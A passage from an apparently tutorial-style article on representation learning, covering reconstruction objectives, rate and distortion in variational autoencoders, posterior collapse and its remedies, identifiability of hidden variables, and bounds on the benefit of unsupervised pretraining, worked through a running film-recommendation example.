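PCA is the simplest example. Its class consists of linear encoders into a few dimensions and linear decoders, and the error is the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. *Elad Hazan's Unsupervised Learning Course* (Naslund, 2017) gives a bound for PCA that is proportional to the number of dimensions kept and to 1/ε². Clustering and sparse coding fit the same definition with different classes.

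The argument for training an encoder to reconstruct its input is that nobody knows the later tasks in advance. If the possible tasks include a question as trivial as "did this viewer watch film 37?" for every film, an encoder that supports all of them has to preserve the whole record. Conversely, good reconstruction is enough if the labels are a Lipschitz function of x, because a classifier can decode the representation first and then work on the result. This is the same step as in Arora and Risteski's error bound, with x in place of h. However, a classifier that decodes first loses little accuracy but needs as many labels as one trained on the original data.

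Arora and Risteski object that an encoder that has to serve every classifier must preserve all the information in x, which makes representation learning the same as lossless compression. Many good compressors make poor representations. Lempel–Ziv, for example, replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, which are of little use to a classifier. Hazan and Ma credit Arora with the connection to compression in the acknowledgements of *A Non-generative Framework and Convex Relaxations for Unsupervised Learning*.

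In the genre example, with 100 genres of 10,000 films each, half of them shared, a lossless code for a record of 18 films takes about 193 bits. Only 6.6 of those bits are about the genre. The genre alone would predict what the viewer likes very well but reconstruct the record very badly, since guessing the 18 films from the genre would get an average of 0.03 right.

Lossy codes can fail in the opposite way, by discarding the information a task needs. Suppose x has two independent entries, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and the label depends only on the sign of the second. The one-dimensional linear code that best reconstructs x keeps the first entry. It preserves 99% of the variance, but a classifier that uses it does no better than chance.

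But the objection applies better to the argument for perfect reconstruction than to Hazan and Ma's definition. The definition compares the learner with the best pair in a class, and the best code with a few dimensions can be very lossy. Naslund notes that lossy compression makes sense when a Lipschitz function measures performance, and Arora and Risteski assume that the label is such a function.

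The framework also has an advantage when the assumed model is wrong. Suppose the film service later wants to predict who would miss the shared films if they were withdrawn. A code that reconstructs the record keeps the information needed for this, which the genre encoder discards. Arora and Risteski's encoder is better when their assumption about the labels is true, but their theorems don't apply when it is false.

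Hazan and Ma's approach can also be easier to compute. The learner doesn't have to recover a true h, and it can return a pair from outside the chosen class if that pair scores about as well as the best one in the class. Hazan and Ma use this freedom to replace hard searches with convex optimisation, which gives them efficient algorithms for several kinds of model that are provably intractable without probabilistic assumptions. Their guarantee covers how well x can be reconstructed, but not whether the code helps a classifier trained on few labels.

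## Can a model fit the data perfectly and ignore its hidden variables?

The film service can build a model that gives every record exactly the right probability but whose hidden variable carries no information about the viewer. The hidden variable has only one possible value, and the decoder is a table of the nine probabilities from the two-type model. This model gives the same p(x) as the two-type model, but its posterior is the same for every viewer, so an encoder based on it returns a constant.

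Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, made the general argument in a 2017 blog post, *Is maximum likelihood useful for representation learning?* A hidden-variable model is a joint distribution, which Huszár, in *a roadmap for Principled Deep Learning*, factors as

p(x, h) = p(h|x) p(x).

The likelihood depends only on p(x), and the representation comes only from p(h|x). If the model family is unrestricted, we can change either one without changing the other. For example, multiplying the true p(x) by any encoder q(h|x), even a useless one, gives a valid model with prior p(h) = Σ_x p(x) q(h|x) and decoder p(x|h) = p(x) q(h|x) / p(h). This model fits perfectly, and its exact posterior is q(h|x).

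Conversely, a model can fit the data very badly and still give the right posterior. Suppose the service wrongly believes that type A picks films a, b and c with probabilities 0.12, 0.02 and 0.86, and type B with 0.02, 0.12 and 0.86. Film a still multiplies the odds of type A by six, b still divides them by six, and c still leaves them unchanged, so every viewer's posterior is exactly right. But the model's log-likelihood averages −3.75 nats per viewer, far below the −2.20 nats of a model that gives all nine records equal probability.

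Fitting the data well favors a useful representation only if the model family is restricted. The original decoder treats the two viewings as independent once the type is fixed, so a model with one type loses 0.067 nats per viewer, and a perfect fit requires the types. A decoder that can store a table of pairs can fit perfectly without them. In *Probabilistic Representation Learning*, Huszár tells students that "there is a mismatch" between what maximum likelihood trains for and how people judge a representation, and leaves open why variational methods often find good representations anyway.

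### Mutual information, rate and distortion

Mutual information measures how much a representation depends on the data. For an encoder q(h|x) and true data distribution p*(x), it is

I = Σ_x Σ_h p*(x) q(h|x) log [q(h|x) / q(h)],

where q(h) = Σ_x p*(x) q(h|x) is the overall distribution of codes. It is zero when the code is independent of x. For discrete data it can't exceed the entropy H = −Σ_x p*(x) log p*(x), which is 2.125 nats for the film records. With the exact posterior of the two-type model, I is 0.33 nats. Knowing a viewer's type for certain would be worth log 2, or 0.69 nats, so two viewings provide a little under half of that.

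Real data make I hard to compute, because q(h) involves a sum over the whole data distribution. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, bound it from both sides with quantities that a VAE already computes. The rate R is the average KL divergence from the encoder's output to the prior, and the distortion D is the average negative log-probability of x given its code:

R = Σ_x Σ_h p*(x) q(h|x) log [q(h|x) / p(h)],

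D = −Σ_x Σ_h p*(x) q(h|x) log p(x|h).

Replacing q(h) with p(h) in the formula for I gives R. The difference R − I equals KL(q(h)‖p(h)), which is never negative, so I ≤ R.

For the other bound, write I as H minus the uncertainty about x that remains once the code is known. The best possible decoder for this encoder is q(x|h) = p*(x) q(h|x) / q(h), and its distortion equals that remaining uncertainty. Any other decoder has a higher distortion, by the average KL divergence from q(x|h) to p(x|h). So I ≥ H − D, and together

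H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

The average ELBO is the average of log p(x|h) minus the average of log [q(h|x) / p(h)], which equals −(D + R). By the inequalities, D + R is at least H, so the average ELBO is at most −H. Every model with D + R = H reaches that maximum, whatever its rate. Here are five choices for the film service.

| What h is | Rate R | Distortion D | R + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
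| The viewer's type, with the exact posterior | 0.329 | 1.796 | 2.125 |
| Whether the first film was c | 0.611 | 1.514 | 2.125 |
| A copy of the record | 2.125 | 0 | 2.125 |
| The viewer's type, with the posterior mode as encoder | 0.693 | 1.653 | 2.346 |

The first four rows have the same ELBO and the same likelihood. In the last row, the encoder puts all its probability on one type and assigns ties to A. Its mutual information is 0.671 nats, which is between the bounds of 0.473 and 0.693. Its ELBO is worse by 0.22 nats, the average KL divergence from this encoder to the true posterior.

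### The same score from very different models

Alemi and colleagues tested this on synthetic data generated by a known process. A binary hidden variable takes one value 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the observation x is that value plus Gaussian noise, rounded to a grid. They chose the noise level so that x carries 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. Their model was flexible enough to copy x into its own hidden variable h or to ignore h completely.

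Training on the ELBO gave a model whose p(x) matched the data, but its rate R was 0.0002 nats and its codes formed a single cluster. Training the same model to minimise D + |σ − R|, with the target rate σ set to 0.5 nats, also gave a p(x) that matched the data. This time the rate was 0.4999 nats, and the codes formed two clusters holding about 70% and 30% of the probability. Each method gave essentially the same result from dozens of random starting points.

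Setting the target at 0.5 nats required knowing the true mutual information, which nobody knows for real data, although Alemi and colleagues think reasonable guesses are easy to make. The model also recovered the right clusters, which the objective doesn't guarantee. By Huszár's construction, a flexible enough model could use 0.5 nats to encode some other feature of x and score just as well. Something else about the model or its training must have favoured the true clusters.

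They trained VAEs on handwritten digits to minimise D + βR, where β weights the rate R and β = 1 gives the ELBO. The table shows results for one architecture, whose decoder predicts each pixel from h and the pixels before it. All figures are in nats per image.

| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | What reconstructions keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing; an 8 can come back as a 3 |
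| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | The digit and the width of the strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | The digit and its individual style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |

The models in the first two rows differ by 0.3 nats in ELBO, but only one has a usable code. Its rate of 6.2 nats is well above the 2.3 needed to identify one of ten digits. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, 14 models scored within about one nat of each other, while their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

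The ELBO is not flat across all rates, though. It is far worse for models with high rates, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to priors too simple to match the distribution of codes. So with real networks, maximising the ELBO does favour some rates over others, and in these experiments it favoured low ones.

### Why posteriors collapse

In posterior collapse, a trained model's posterior equals its prior, so h carries no information about x. Often only some of the hidden dimensions collapse. Researchers disagree about the cause.

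Many blame powerful decoders when a model ignores h. Language models and the best pixel models of the 2010s were autoregressive. They predict each word or pixel from the earlier ones, so such a decoder can learn p(x) without any help from h. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* that a code that helps with only one part of x can't reduce the sum of rate and distortion, because each nat it saves in distortion adds at least a nat of rate. The encoder's errors then favor ignoring h. If the model ignores h, its posterior equals its prior, and an encoder can match that exactly by ignoring x. If the model uses h, any error in q worsens its score, as in the last row of the film table, where the two-type model scores worse than the constant. When Razavi and colleagues trained models without any countermeasure, the rate fell to practically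 zero within a few thousand training steps and never recovered.

A powerful decoder does not always cause collapse. Zhang and colleagues report that a VAE with a full autoregressive decoder kept using its code h when they left out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's activations. They think long-range structure is harder for such decoders to learn than local detail, so the model encodes that structure in h.

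A model can ignore its hidden variables even when its decoder is linear. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies this in probabilistic PCA, where the posterior can be computed exactly. In the earlier example x = wh + noise, maximum likelihood matches the model's variance for x, w² + σ², to the data's variance of 4, so it gives w² = 3 when the noise variance σ² is 1. If we fix σ² at 5 instead, the noise alone gives x more variance than the data has, so the best w is zero and h has no effect on x. This collapsed model is the true maximum of the likelihood, with no approximation involved.

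If σ² is also free, the likelihood doesn't determine how much this one-dimensional model uses h. Any pair with w² + σ² = 4 has the same likelihood, while the mutual information, ½ log(4/σ²), ranges from zero to infinity. With more observed dimensions than hidden ones, the likelihood usually does determine this, because the same σ² has to account for the directions that h leaves out. Lucas and colleagues conclude that learning σ² is necessary for using all the hidden dimensions. They also prove that in the linear case the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood, so its KL term is not what makes a linear model ignore hidden variables.

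They then trained deep VAEs with 200 hidden dimensions on digits, learning σ² from different starting values. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images.

| Starting σ² | Learned σ² | Collapsed dimensions | Average rate, nats | Training ELBO, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 74% | 73.8 | −1,022 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 48% | 106.3 | −1,011 |
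| 0.1 | 1.19 | 29% | 116.1 | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 23% | 121.9 | −1,031 |

Final noise levels were similar, but the starting value had a large effect on how many dimensions remained in use, which the linear theory doesn't predict. About half the dimensions had collapsed in the model with the best ELBO, so the ELBO would be a poor guide for avoiding collapse. Losing some dimensions may be harmless, since 200 is a lot for small images of digits.

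Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a similar threshold for the whole code. It collapses when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is the variance along the data's most variable direction. They describe a sudden jump in the KL divergence at that point. In the one-dimensional linear example, the KL divergence instead falls continuously to zero as σ² rises to 4, and only its slope jumps.

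Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, put the cause in the model and the data. They call h non-identifiable when p(x|h) is the same for every h, which is a stronger condition than the usual one, and prove that the posterior collapses exactly when this happens. The proof is Bayes' rule in the form

p(h|x) / p(h) = p(x|h) / p(x).

The posterior p(h|x) equals the prior p(h) for every h exactly when p(x|h) doesn't vary with h. The theorem is close to a restatement of this definition, and it doesn't explain why training ends at a collapsed θ when another θ fits equally well without collapsing. This question arises in the paper's main example, where a flexible mixture model fitted to two well-separated clusters has two kinds of likelihood maximiser. One has a component for each cluster, and in the other both components reproduce the whole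 dataset.

The theorem shows that collapse can happen without approximate inference. Energy-based models, which people can train without the ELBO, provide further evidence. *Representation Learning with Latent Variable Models* (2023) cites one whose codes carried little information and a type of RBM whose codes were nearly a deterministic function of x. But approximate inference can also cause collapse by itself, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the film service's encoder returns one half for everyone, its output carries no information, even though the two-type model's exact posterior does.

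### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight on the rate by setting β below 1. Along the line D + R = H, the objective D + βR equals H + (β − 1)R. This is lowest at the copying end when β is just below 1 and at R = 0 when β is just above 1, so no value of β selects a point in between. Real models don't lie exactly on the line, which is why the digit experiment produced intermediate rates. Razavi and colleagues still found it hard to reach a chosen rate on small colour photographs, because many attempts ended with either a collapsed code or a very large rate. Lucas and colleagues note that with a Gaussian decoder, changing β affects the network's training in the same way as changing the noise variance σ². For example, β = 0.2 with σ² = 1 is equivalent to the plain ELBO with σ² = 0.2, apart from the size of the training steps.

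Annealing raises the weight on the rate from 0 to 1 during training, so that the decoder learns to use h before the rate is penalised. The 6.2-nat digit model used annealing. But Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed, and in the experiments by Razavi and colleagues it collapsed as soon as the weight approached 1. The target-rate objective from the toy experiment avoids this by penalising any departure from the chosen rate throughout training.

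Wang and colleagues change the decoder so that different values of h always give different distributions over x. They build it from gradients of convex functions, which never map two inputs to the same output. On clothing images, the estimated mutual information rose from 0.9 in an ordinary VAE to 2.6, and the test log-likelihood improved from −258.8 to −242.3. On text from Yahoo, the mutual information rose from 0.0 to 1.1, while the log-likelihood barely changed, from −519.7 to −519.5. Training takes much more computation because it needs gradients of gradients. The guarantee rules out only exact collapse. A linear decoder with w = 0.01 and unit noise never gives two values of h the same distribution, but h carries just 0.00005 nats of information about x.

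Razavi and colleagues keep the ELBO and the powerful decoder, but choose the encoder's and prior's distributions so that the rate can't fall below some δ. For example, if the prior is a standard normal and the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean m and a fixed variance of 1/4, the KL divergence is ½m² + 0.32 nats, so δ is 0.32 nats.

A minimum rate does not guarantee that h carries information about x. An encoder that outputs m = 0 for every x has a rate of 0.32 nats and conveys nothing. But the minimum rate does create an incentive to use h. If the means are normally distributed across the data with variance 3/4, the rate rises to 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information. An extra 0.37 nats of rate can therefore cut the distortion by 0.69 nats. In general, a model that ignores h has D + R of at least H + δ, so it no longer ties with models that use h.

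Their δ-VAE uses a sequence of codes, one for each row of an image. The prior makes neighbouring codes correlated, while the encoder treats them as independent, and this mismatch sets δ. For n rows and one hidden dimension per row with correlation α, the minimum rate is

δ = ½ [(n − 2) log(1 + α²) − log(1 − α²)].

With 32 rows and α = 0.5, that is 3.5 nats. The encoder computes each code from only the current and later parts of the image, because the decoder already has the earlier parts.

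On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a δ-VAE reached 2.83 bits per colour value on test images, the same as its decoder trained without hidden variables. On text it was slightly worse than the decoder alone, at 3.58 nats per word piece against 3.55. The hidden variables did not improve the likelihood, but a linear classifier trained on them identified the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph 68% of the time. This was for the model with the highest rate, 92 bits per image out of about 8,700 for the whole image. Accuracy generally rose with the rate, but Razavi and colleagues found that a better log-likelihood did not necessarily bring better classification.

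Eight years after the first target-rate experiments, the field has several partial remedies for posterior collapse but no agreed cause, and new proposals are still appearing. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, object that earlier guarantees against collapse constrain the network's design. They define collapse locally, around individual data points, and add a loss term that works with any architecture. *λ-VAE* (2026) attributes collapse to a polarisation that is both an early sign of collapse and a cause of more, and proposes evening out variances to fix it.

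### A high rate can still be useless

Preventing collapse ensures that h contains some information about x, but not necessarily the information needed for later classification. In the film table, a code for whether the first film was c has a rate of 0.611 nats, almost twice the rate of a code for the viewer's type. Both types pick c with the same probability, so the first code is useless for predicting who accepts an offer when acceptance depends on type.

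*Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) gives an example with images. One model stores the positions of objects in its code and leaves their appearance to the decoder. Another has a lower rate and blurrier reconstructions, but its code is more informative about what the objects are. The first is better for finding objects and the second for classifying them, but their rates and distortions don't show which model suits which task. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* points out that any invertible scrambling of the code leaves its mutual information with the data unchanged, although it can make a linear classifier fail.

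Zhang and colleagues found a case where codes with less information worked better for a linear classifier. They compared four autoencoders trained on digit images, with decoders ranging from one that treats pixels as independent given h to one that conditions on all earlier pixels. From the weakest decoder to the strongest, the estimated mutual information between the image and h fell from 49.8 to 10.7. Accuracy with a small neural network fell by about one percentage point, so the codes had lost a little information about digit identity, but the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 90.9% to 95.2%. A decoder that conditions only on pixels up to two away gave the same linear-probe accuracy, with mutual information of 12.3. In these models, the decoder handled local detail such as stroke texture, and the code represented the overall shape.

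## When does a good fit guarantee a representation that helps a classifier?

Even when the decoder can't be an arbitrary table of records, several models may fit the data equally well. The usefulness of the fitted h then depends on how those models differ and on whether a classifier trained on a few labels can correct for the differences.

### What the distribution of x leaves open

So far the film service has known that half of its viewers are type A, so the types were determined except for their names. If it also has to learn the split, two viewings per person are not enough to determine the types. Suppose 40% of viewers pick films a, b and c with probabilities 0.656, 0.044 and 0.3, and the other 60% with probabilities 0.146, 0.554 and 0.3. Up to rounding, every pair of viewings has the same probability as under the original types. Any split between about 34:66 and 66:34 can give the same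 pair probabilities, with suitable film probabilities.

This error affects the representation. Viewers who watched a and b have posterior probability 0.50 of being type A under the original types, but 0.19 under the 40:60 version. If the service fits the wrong version and then learns an acceptance rate for each type by least squares, it predicts that 22% of these viewers will accept the offer, but 30% do. More pairs of viewings or more labels would not remove the error, but a third viewing per person would, because the two versions give (a, a, a) different probabilities, 0.109 and 0.115.

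The undetermined rotation in probabilistic PCA is a similar problem, and it arises because a standard Gaussian has the same density in every direction. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains it by counting. A Gaussian is fixed by its means and covariances, and ten variables have only 55 variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 entries of a ten-by-ten mixing matrix. With a linear decoder and as many hidden variables as observed ones, the problem disappears if the entries of h are independent and non-Gaussian. This is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), which can separate mixed signals into their original sources.

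With a nonlinear decoder, independence and non-Gaussianity are no longer enough to identify the hidden variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this in 1999, using a construction that goes back to Georges Darmois. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe x = (h₁ + h₂, h₂). A second model could use the rank of x₁, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as its first hidden variable. Its second could be the rank of x₂ among points with the same x₁, which for a point (ξ₁, ξ₂) is P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁). Both ranks are uniform, and they are independent because the second is uniform whatever x₁ is. With the right decoder, this model gives exactly the same p(x) as the true one, but its code for the point with h = (0.6, 0.6) is (0.68, 0.5).

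The same trick works after almost any smooth, invertible transformation of x, so nearly any function of the data could be a hidden variable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence is the only requirement.

Ordinary VAEs have both this problem and the rotation problem because their prior is a standard Gaussian. For example, suppose we twist a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud of codes by rotating each point about the origin by half a turn per unit of distance from it. The cloud has the same density in every direction, so its distribution doesn't change, and a decoder that first undoes the twist gives the same p(x). If the label is the sign of h₁, a linear classifier is perfect on the original codes, but no line through the origin classifies more than about 57% of the twisted codes correctly.

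Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that every continuous prior with independent entries has infinitely many such rearrangements in which each new entry depends on every old one. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, showed that with a flexible decoder, no fixed prior determines h. A useful code therefore has to come from a further restriction, additional data or the way training happens to turn out.

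### Training 12,000 autoencoders to find the true factors

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether VAEs find the true factors in practice. They used seven image data sets generated from known factors and six VAE variants designed to give disentangled codes, in which each factor affects only one entry. They trained each variant on each data set at six strengths of its extra penalty, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same network architecture and ten hidden dimensions.

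On average, the variant explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The ELBO, the reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the prior showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the settings on a data set whose factors they knew. The chosen model did at least as well as a random one 81% of the time on the same data set with a new seed, but only 59% of the time on a different data set.

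They then trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes, and compared their accuracy with 100 labels and with 10,000. Classifiers trained on codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer labels. On simple drawings of shapes, the more disentangled codes did give higher accuracy, but possibly only because they contained more information. A longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes more cautiously that greater disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Few of the models were reliably disentangled, so the experiment can't show how useful a fully disentangled code would be.

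### How side information helps

Khemakhem and colleagues make h identifiable by also observing a variable u, such as a time period or a class label. The entries of h are independent once u is fixed, but their distributions change with u. The decoder is the same for every u and, before noise is added, maps different values of h to different outputs.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof for the case without noise. For each value of u,

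log p_u(x) = Σ_i [b_i(h_i) + λ_{u,i} q_i(h_i)] + log |det J(x)| + a constant,

where J contains the derivatives of the map from x back to h. If only the variance of each h_i changes with u, q_i(h_i) is h_i². The b_i and J terms don't depend on u, so they cancel when we subtract the equation for a reference value, u = 0:

log p_u(x) − log p_0(x) = Σ_i (λ_{u,i} − λ_{0,i}) q_i(h_i) + a constant.

The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of the data. If two models agree on it for enough values of u, we can solve for the q_i of one model as linear combinations of those of the other. The nonlinear part of the decoder drops out. Under some further conditions, such as independence across the whole data set, the remaining linear mixture reduces to a reordering of the entries. The theorem then lets us recover each q_i(h_i), which may be only the square of h_i.

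With n hidden variables and k functions q per variable, the guarantee needs nk + 1 values of u. Five Gaussian variables whose means and variances both change have two functions each, so they need eleven values. Even with enough values of u, the rotation remains undetermined if only the means of Gaussian variables change.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with five hidden variables, 40 time segments and 1,000 points per segment. Their VAE used the segment labels, and its codes had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true hidden variables. An ordinary VAE and two of the variants designed for disentanglement did much worse. Here u is itself a kind of label, though not necessarily the one the later classifier predicts. The theorem also doesn't cover the film service. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended it to discrete data but withdrew that claim after finding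 an error in the proof.

Another option is to restrict the decoder. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe identifiability results for decoders made of linear pieces and for decoders in which each hidden variable affects only some of the observed ones. But a restriction can be too strong. For example, requiring the decoder's matrix of derivatives to be orthogonal everywhere leaves only linear decoders.

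### When two fits are nearly equal

These theorems assume that the two models give exactly the same distribution, but trained models only come close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family that includes language models, where the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), with the encoder f representing the text and g the word. If two such models agree exactly, and their vectors point in enough different directions, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. They proved that a small KL divergence between the models does not guarantee this, however small it is.

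Four possible next words, cat, dog, car and bus, are enough to illustrate their construction. One model places the words' vectors, each of length 10, a quarter-turn apart around a circle in that order. The other model swaps dog and car. In both, f(x) has length 1 and points in the direction of the right word's vector, which gives that word a probability of 99.99%. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.0005 nats, since they assign different probabilities only to very improbable words. But a linear probe separating animals from vehicles could classify all four words correctly on the first model and at most three on the second, because the second model puts the two animals on opposite sides of the circle.

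Making the word vectors longer brings the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the representations. Nielsen and colleagues also found very different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. They defined another distance between models, based on log-probabilities, and proved that models close in this distance have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer in this distance and had more similar representations.

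### What a later classifier can undo

Whether an ambiguity in h matters depends on the classifier and on how many labels it has.

| Change to h | Classifiers that can undo it | Classifiers that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed clusters | Any classifier with one weight per cluster | None, if training happens after the renaming |
| Rotation | A linear classifier | A threshold on a single entry |
| Other invertible linear map | A linear classifier with plenty of labels | A linear classifier with fewer labels than entries |
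| A separate increasing curve for each entry | A decision tree | A linear classifier |
| Nonlinear mixing, such as the twist | A flexible classifier with plenty of labels | A linear classifier |
| Merging of values that have different labels | None | All |

For example, suppose the label is the sign of h₁, and we rotate a code with two Gaussian entries by 45 degrees. A linear classifier trained on the rotated codes is still perfect, but a threshold on one entry is right only 75% of the time. When labels are scarce, stretching the codes does more damage than rotating them. With more entries than labels, many linear predictors fit the labels perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. A stretched entry needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so stretching can change which predictor is chosen, but rotation can't.

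Since an invertible change loses no information, its main cost is extra labels, which can defeat the purpose of learning a representation.

### A guarantee for fitting first and classifying later

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, turn these considerations into a bound on prediction error. They assume that the data come from a hidden-variable model in some class Φ, and that the label y depends on x only through h, by a rule ψ from a class Ψ. Their procedure has two steps:

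1. Use m unlabelled points to find the θ that maximises the log-likelihood of x.
2. Hold θ fixed, and use n labelled points to find the rule ψ with the lowest average loss.

For squared loss, the predictor in the second step is

g(x) = Σ_h p_θ(h|x) E_ψ[y|h],

where E_ψ[y|h] is the average label for that value of h. It averages over the posterior, as in the earlier 44% prediction for a viewer who watched (a, c), and doesn't use the mode. So the guarantee doesn't cover the common practice of training a classifier on the posterior mode. On the other hand, it doesn't need a valid encoder in Arora and Risteski's sense. Two viewings leave a lot of doubt about a viewer's type, but the predictor can still be optimal if the posterior probabilities are right.

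Unlabelled data can be useless in this setting. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian vector and h = Ax for an unknown matrix A. The distribution of x is the same for every A, so we can't learn anything about h from unlabelled points, however many we have. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) show something similar in a small experiment in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*. Their data had two classes of points on two intersecting discs, with only 15 labels, and they learned representations with kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA. Increasing the number of unlabelled points from 10 to 1,000 did not improve the classifier, though it did help a method that learns from altered copies of each point.

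Ge and colleagues therefore assume an informative condition. It uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For every model θ in the class, there has to be a harmless transformation T such that

TV(T∘p_θ(x, h), p*(x, h)) ≤ κ · TV(p_θ(x), p*(x)).

A transformation is harmless if some change to the rule ψ cancels its effect on predictions, as when we rename clusters or rotate Gaussian factors. The constant κ measures how large the error in the relationship between x and h can be relative to the error in the distribution of x. In the example with h = Ax, the right-hand side is always zero but the left-hand side can be nonzero, so no finite κ works. For the same reason, no finite κ works for the film service with two viewings and an unknown split, or for any class that contains both the two-type model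 and the table decoder with a constant h.

The proof has three steps. With high probability, the maximum-likelihood model is within about 3√(C_Φ/m) of the truth in total variation. The informative condition multiplies this by κ to limit the error in the relationship between x and h. Choosing ψ from n labelled points adds an error of about √(C_Ψ/n). Leaving out constants, including κ, the excess risk, which is how much worse the predictor does than the best possible one, is of order

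√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n).

C_Φ measures the size of the class of hidden-variable models as the logarithm of the number of functions needed so that every density in the class lies below one of them, with at most 1/m of area between the two. C_Ψ is the logarithm of the number of label rules, counting rules that give nearly the same losses as one. For ordinary parametric models, both are roughly proportional to the number of free parameters. A learner that uses only the labelled points has to choose θ and ψ together, and its bound is √(C_Φ∘Ψ/n), where C_Φ∘Ψ is the complexity of the combined class. Unlabelled data help most when m is much larger than n and the label rule is much simpler than the model of x.

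Ge and colleagues show that using maximum likelihood in the second step as well can fail. In their example, x takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and h and the label both equal x. The class also contains models that move all the probability of one particular value to the value 1. Any finite sample misses some values, so a model that rules out one of the missing values has a higher likelihood than the true model. If that value later appears among the labelled points, the log-likelihood is minus infinity for every label rule, so maximizing it no longer identifies the true one. Their proof assumes that the learner then picks the wrong rule.

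With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled points, this happens at least about 23% of the time, even in very large samples. With 100 times as many unlabelled points, the same calculation gives only 0.4%. Minimising a bounded loss avoids the problem, because one strange point can change the average loss only slightly.

### The numbers in a factor model

Ge and colleagues apply their theory to a factor model, x = Bh + noise, with d observed variables, r hidden factors and a label that is a linear function of h plus noise. With d = 1,000, r = 10, m = 1,000,000 unlabelled points and n = 2,000 labelled ones, the general square-root form of the bound gives √(dr/m) + √(r/n), or about 0.17. A sharper analysis of this model gives an excess risk of order

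d/m + r/n = 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006.

Linear regression on the labelled points alone gives d/n = 0.5. These figures leave out all constants, which are large. In the sharper theorem, d/m is multiplied by (D² + 1)⁶(D⁴ + 1/σ_min⁴). Here D is the larger of B's largest singular value and the length of the coefficient vector that links h to the label, and σ_min is B's smallest singular value.

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, calculated the limiting error exactly, instead of bounding it. As m and n grow in a fixed ratio, the excess risk multiplied by n approaches

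σ² × (number of features) + (n/m) × (a random term from errors in the representation),

where σ² is the variance in the label that x can't predict. The first term is the error of ordinary regression on perfect features, and no amount of unlabelled data can reduce it.

Tinati and Tu's formula for the factor model appears to contain a mistake, because its random term shrinks as the factors get weaker, although weak factors are harder to find. If all the singular values of B equal s and the coefficient vector has length 1, the standard sampling errors of principal components give a random term that averages (d − r) / [s²(1 + s²)], which agrees with their formula at s = 1. The table uses this corrected version, with label noise of variance 1 and the same d, r, m and n.

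| Factor strength s | Bound of Ge and colleagues, without absolute constants | Two-stage limit | Least squares on 2,000 labels | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.012 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.008 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 251 | 0.006 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The rough figure of 0.006 is close to the actual error, but the theorem it comes from gives a much weaker guarantee. For s = 0.5 and s = 2, the bound is higher than the error of always predicting zero. Plain least squares does worse than predicting zero because it has to estimate 1,000 coefficients from 2,000 labels. A labels-only method that shrinks its coefficients would do better, so the table somewhat overstates the benefit of unlabelled data.

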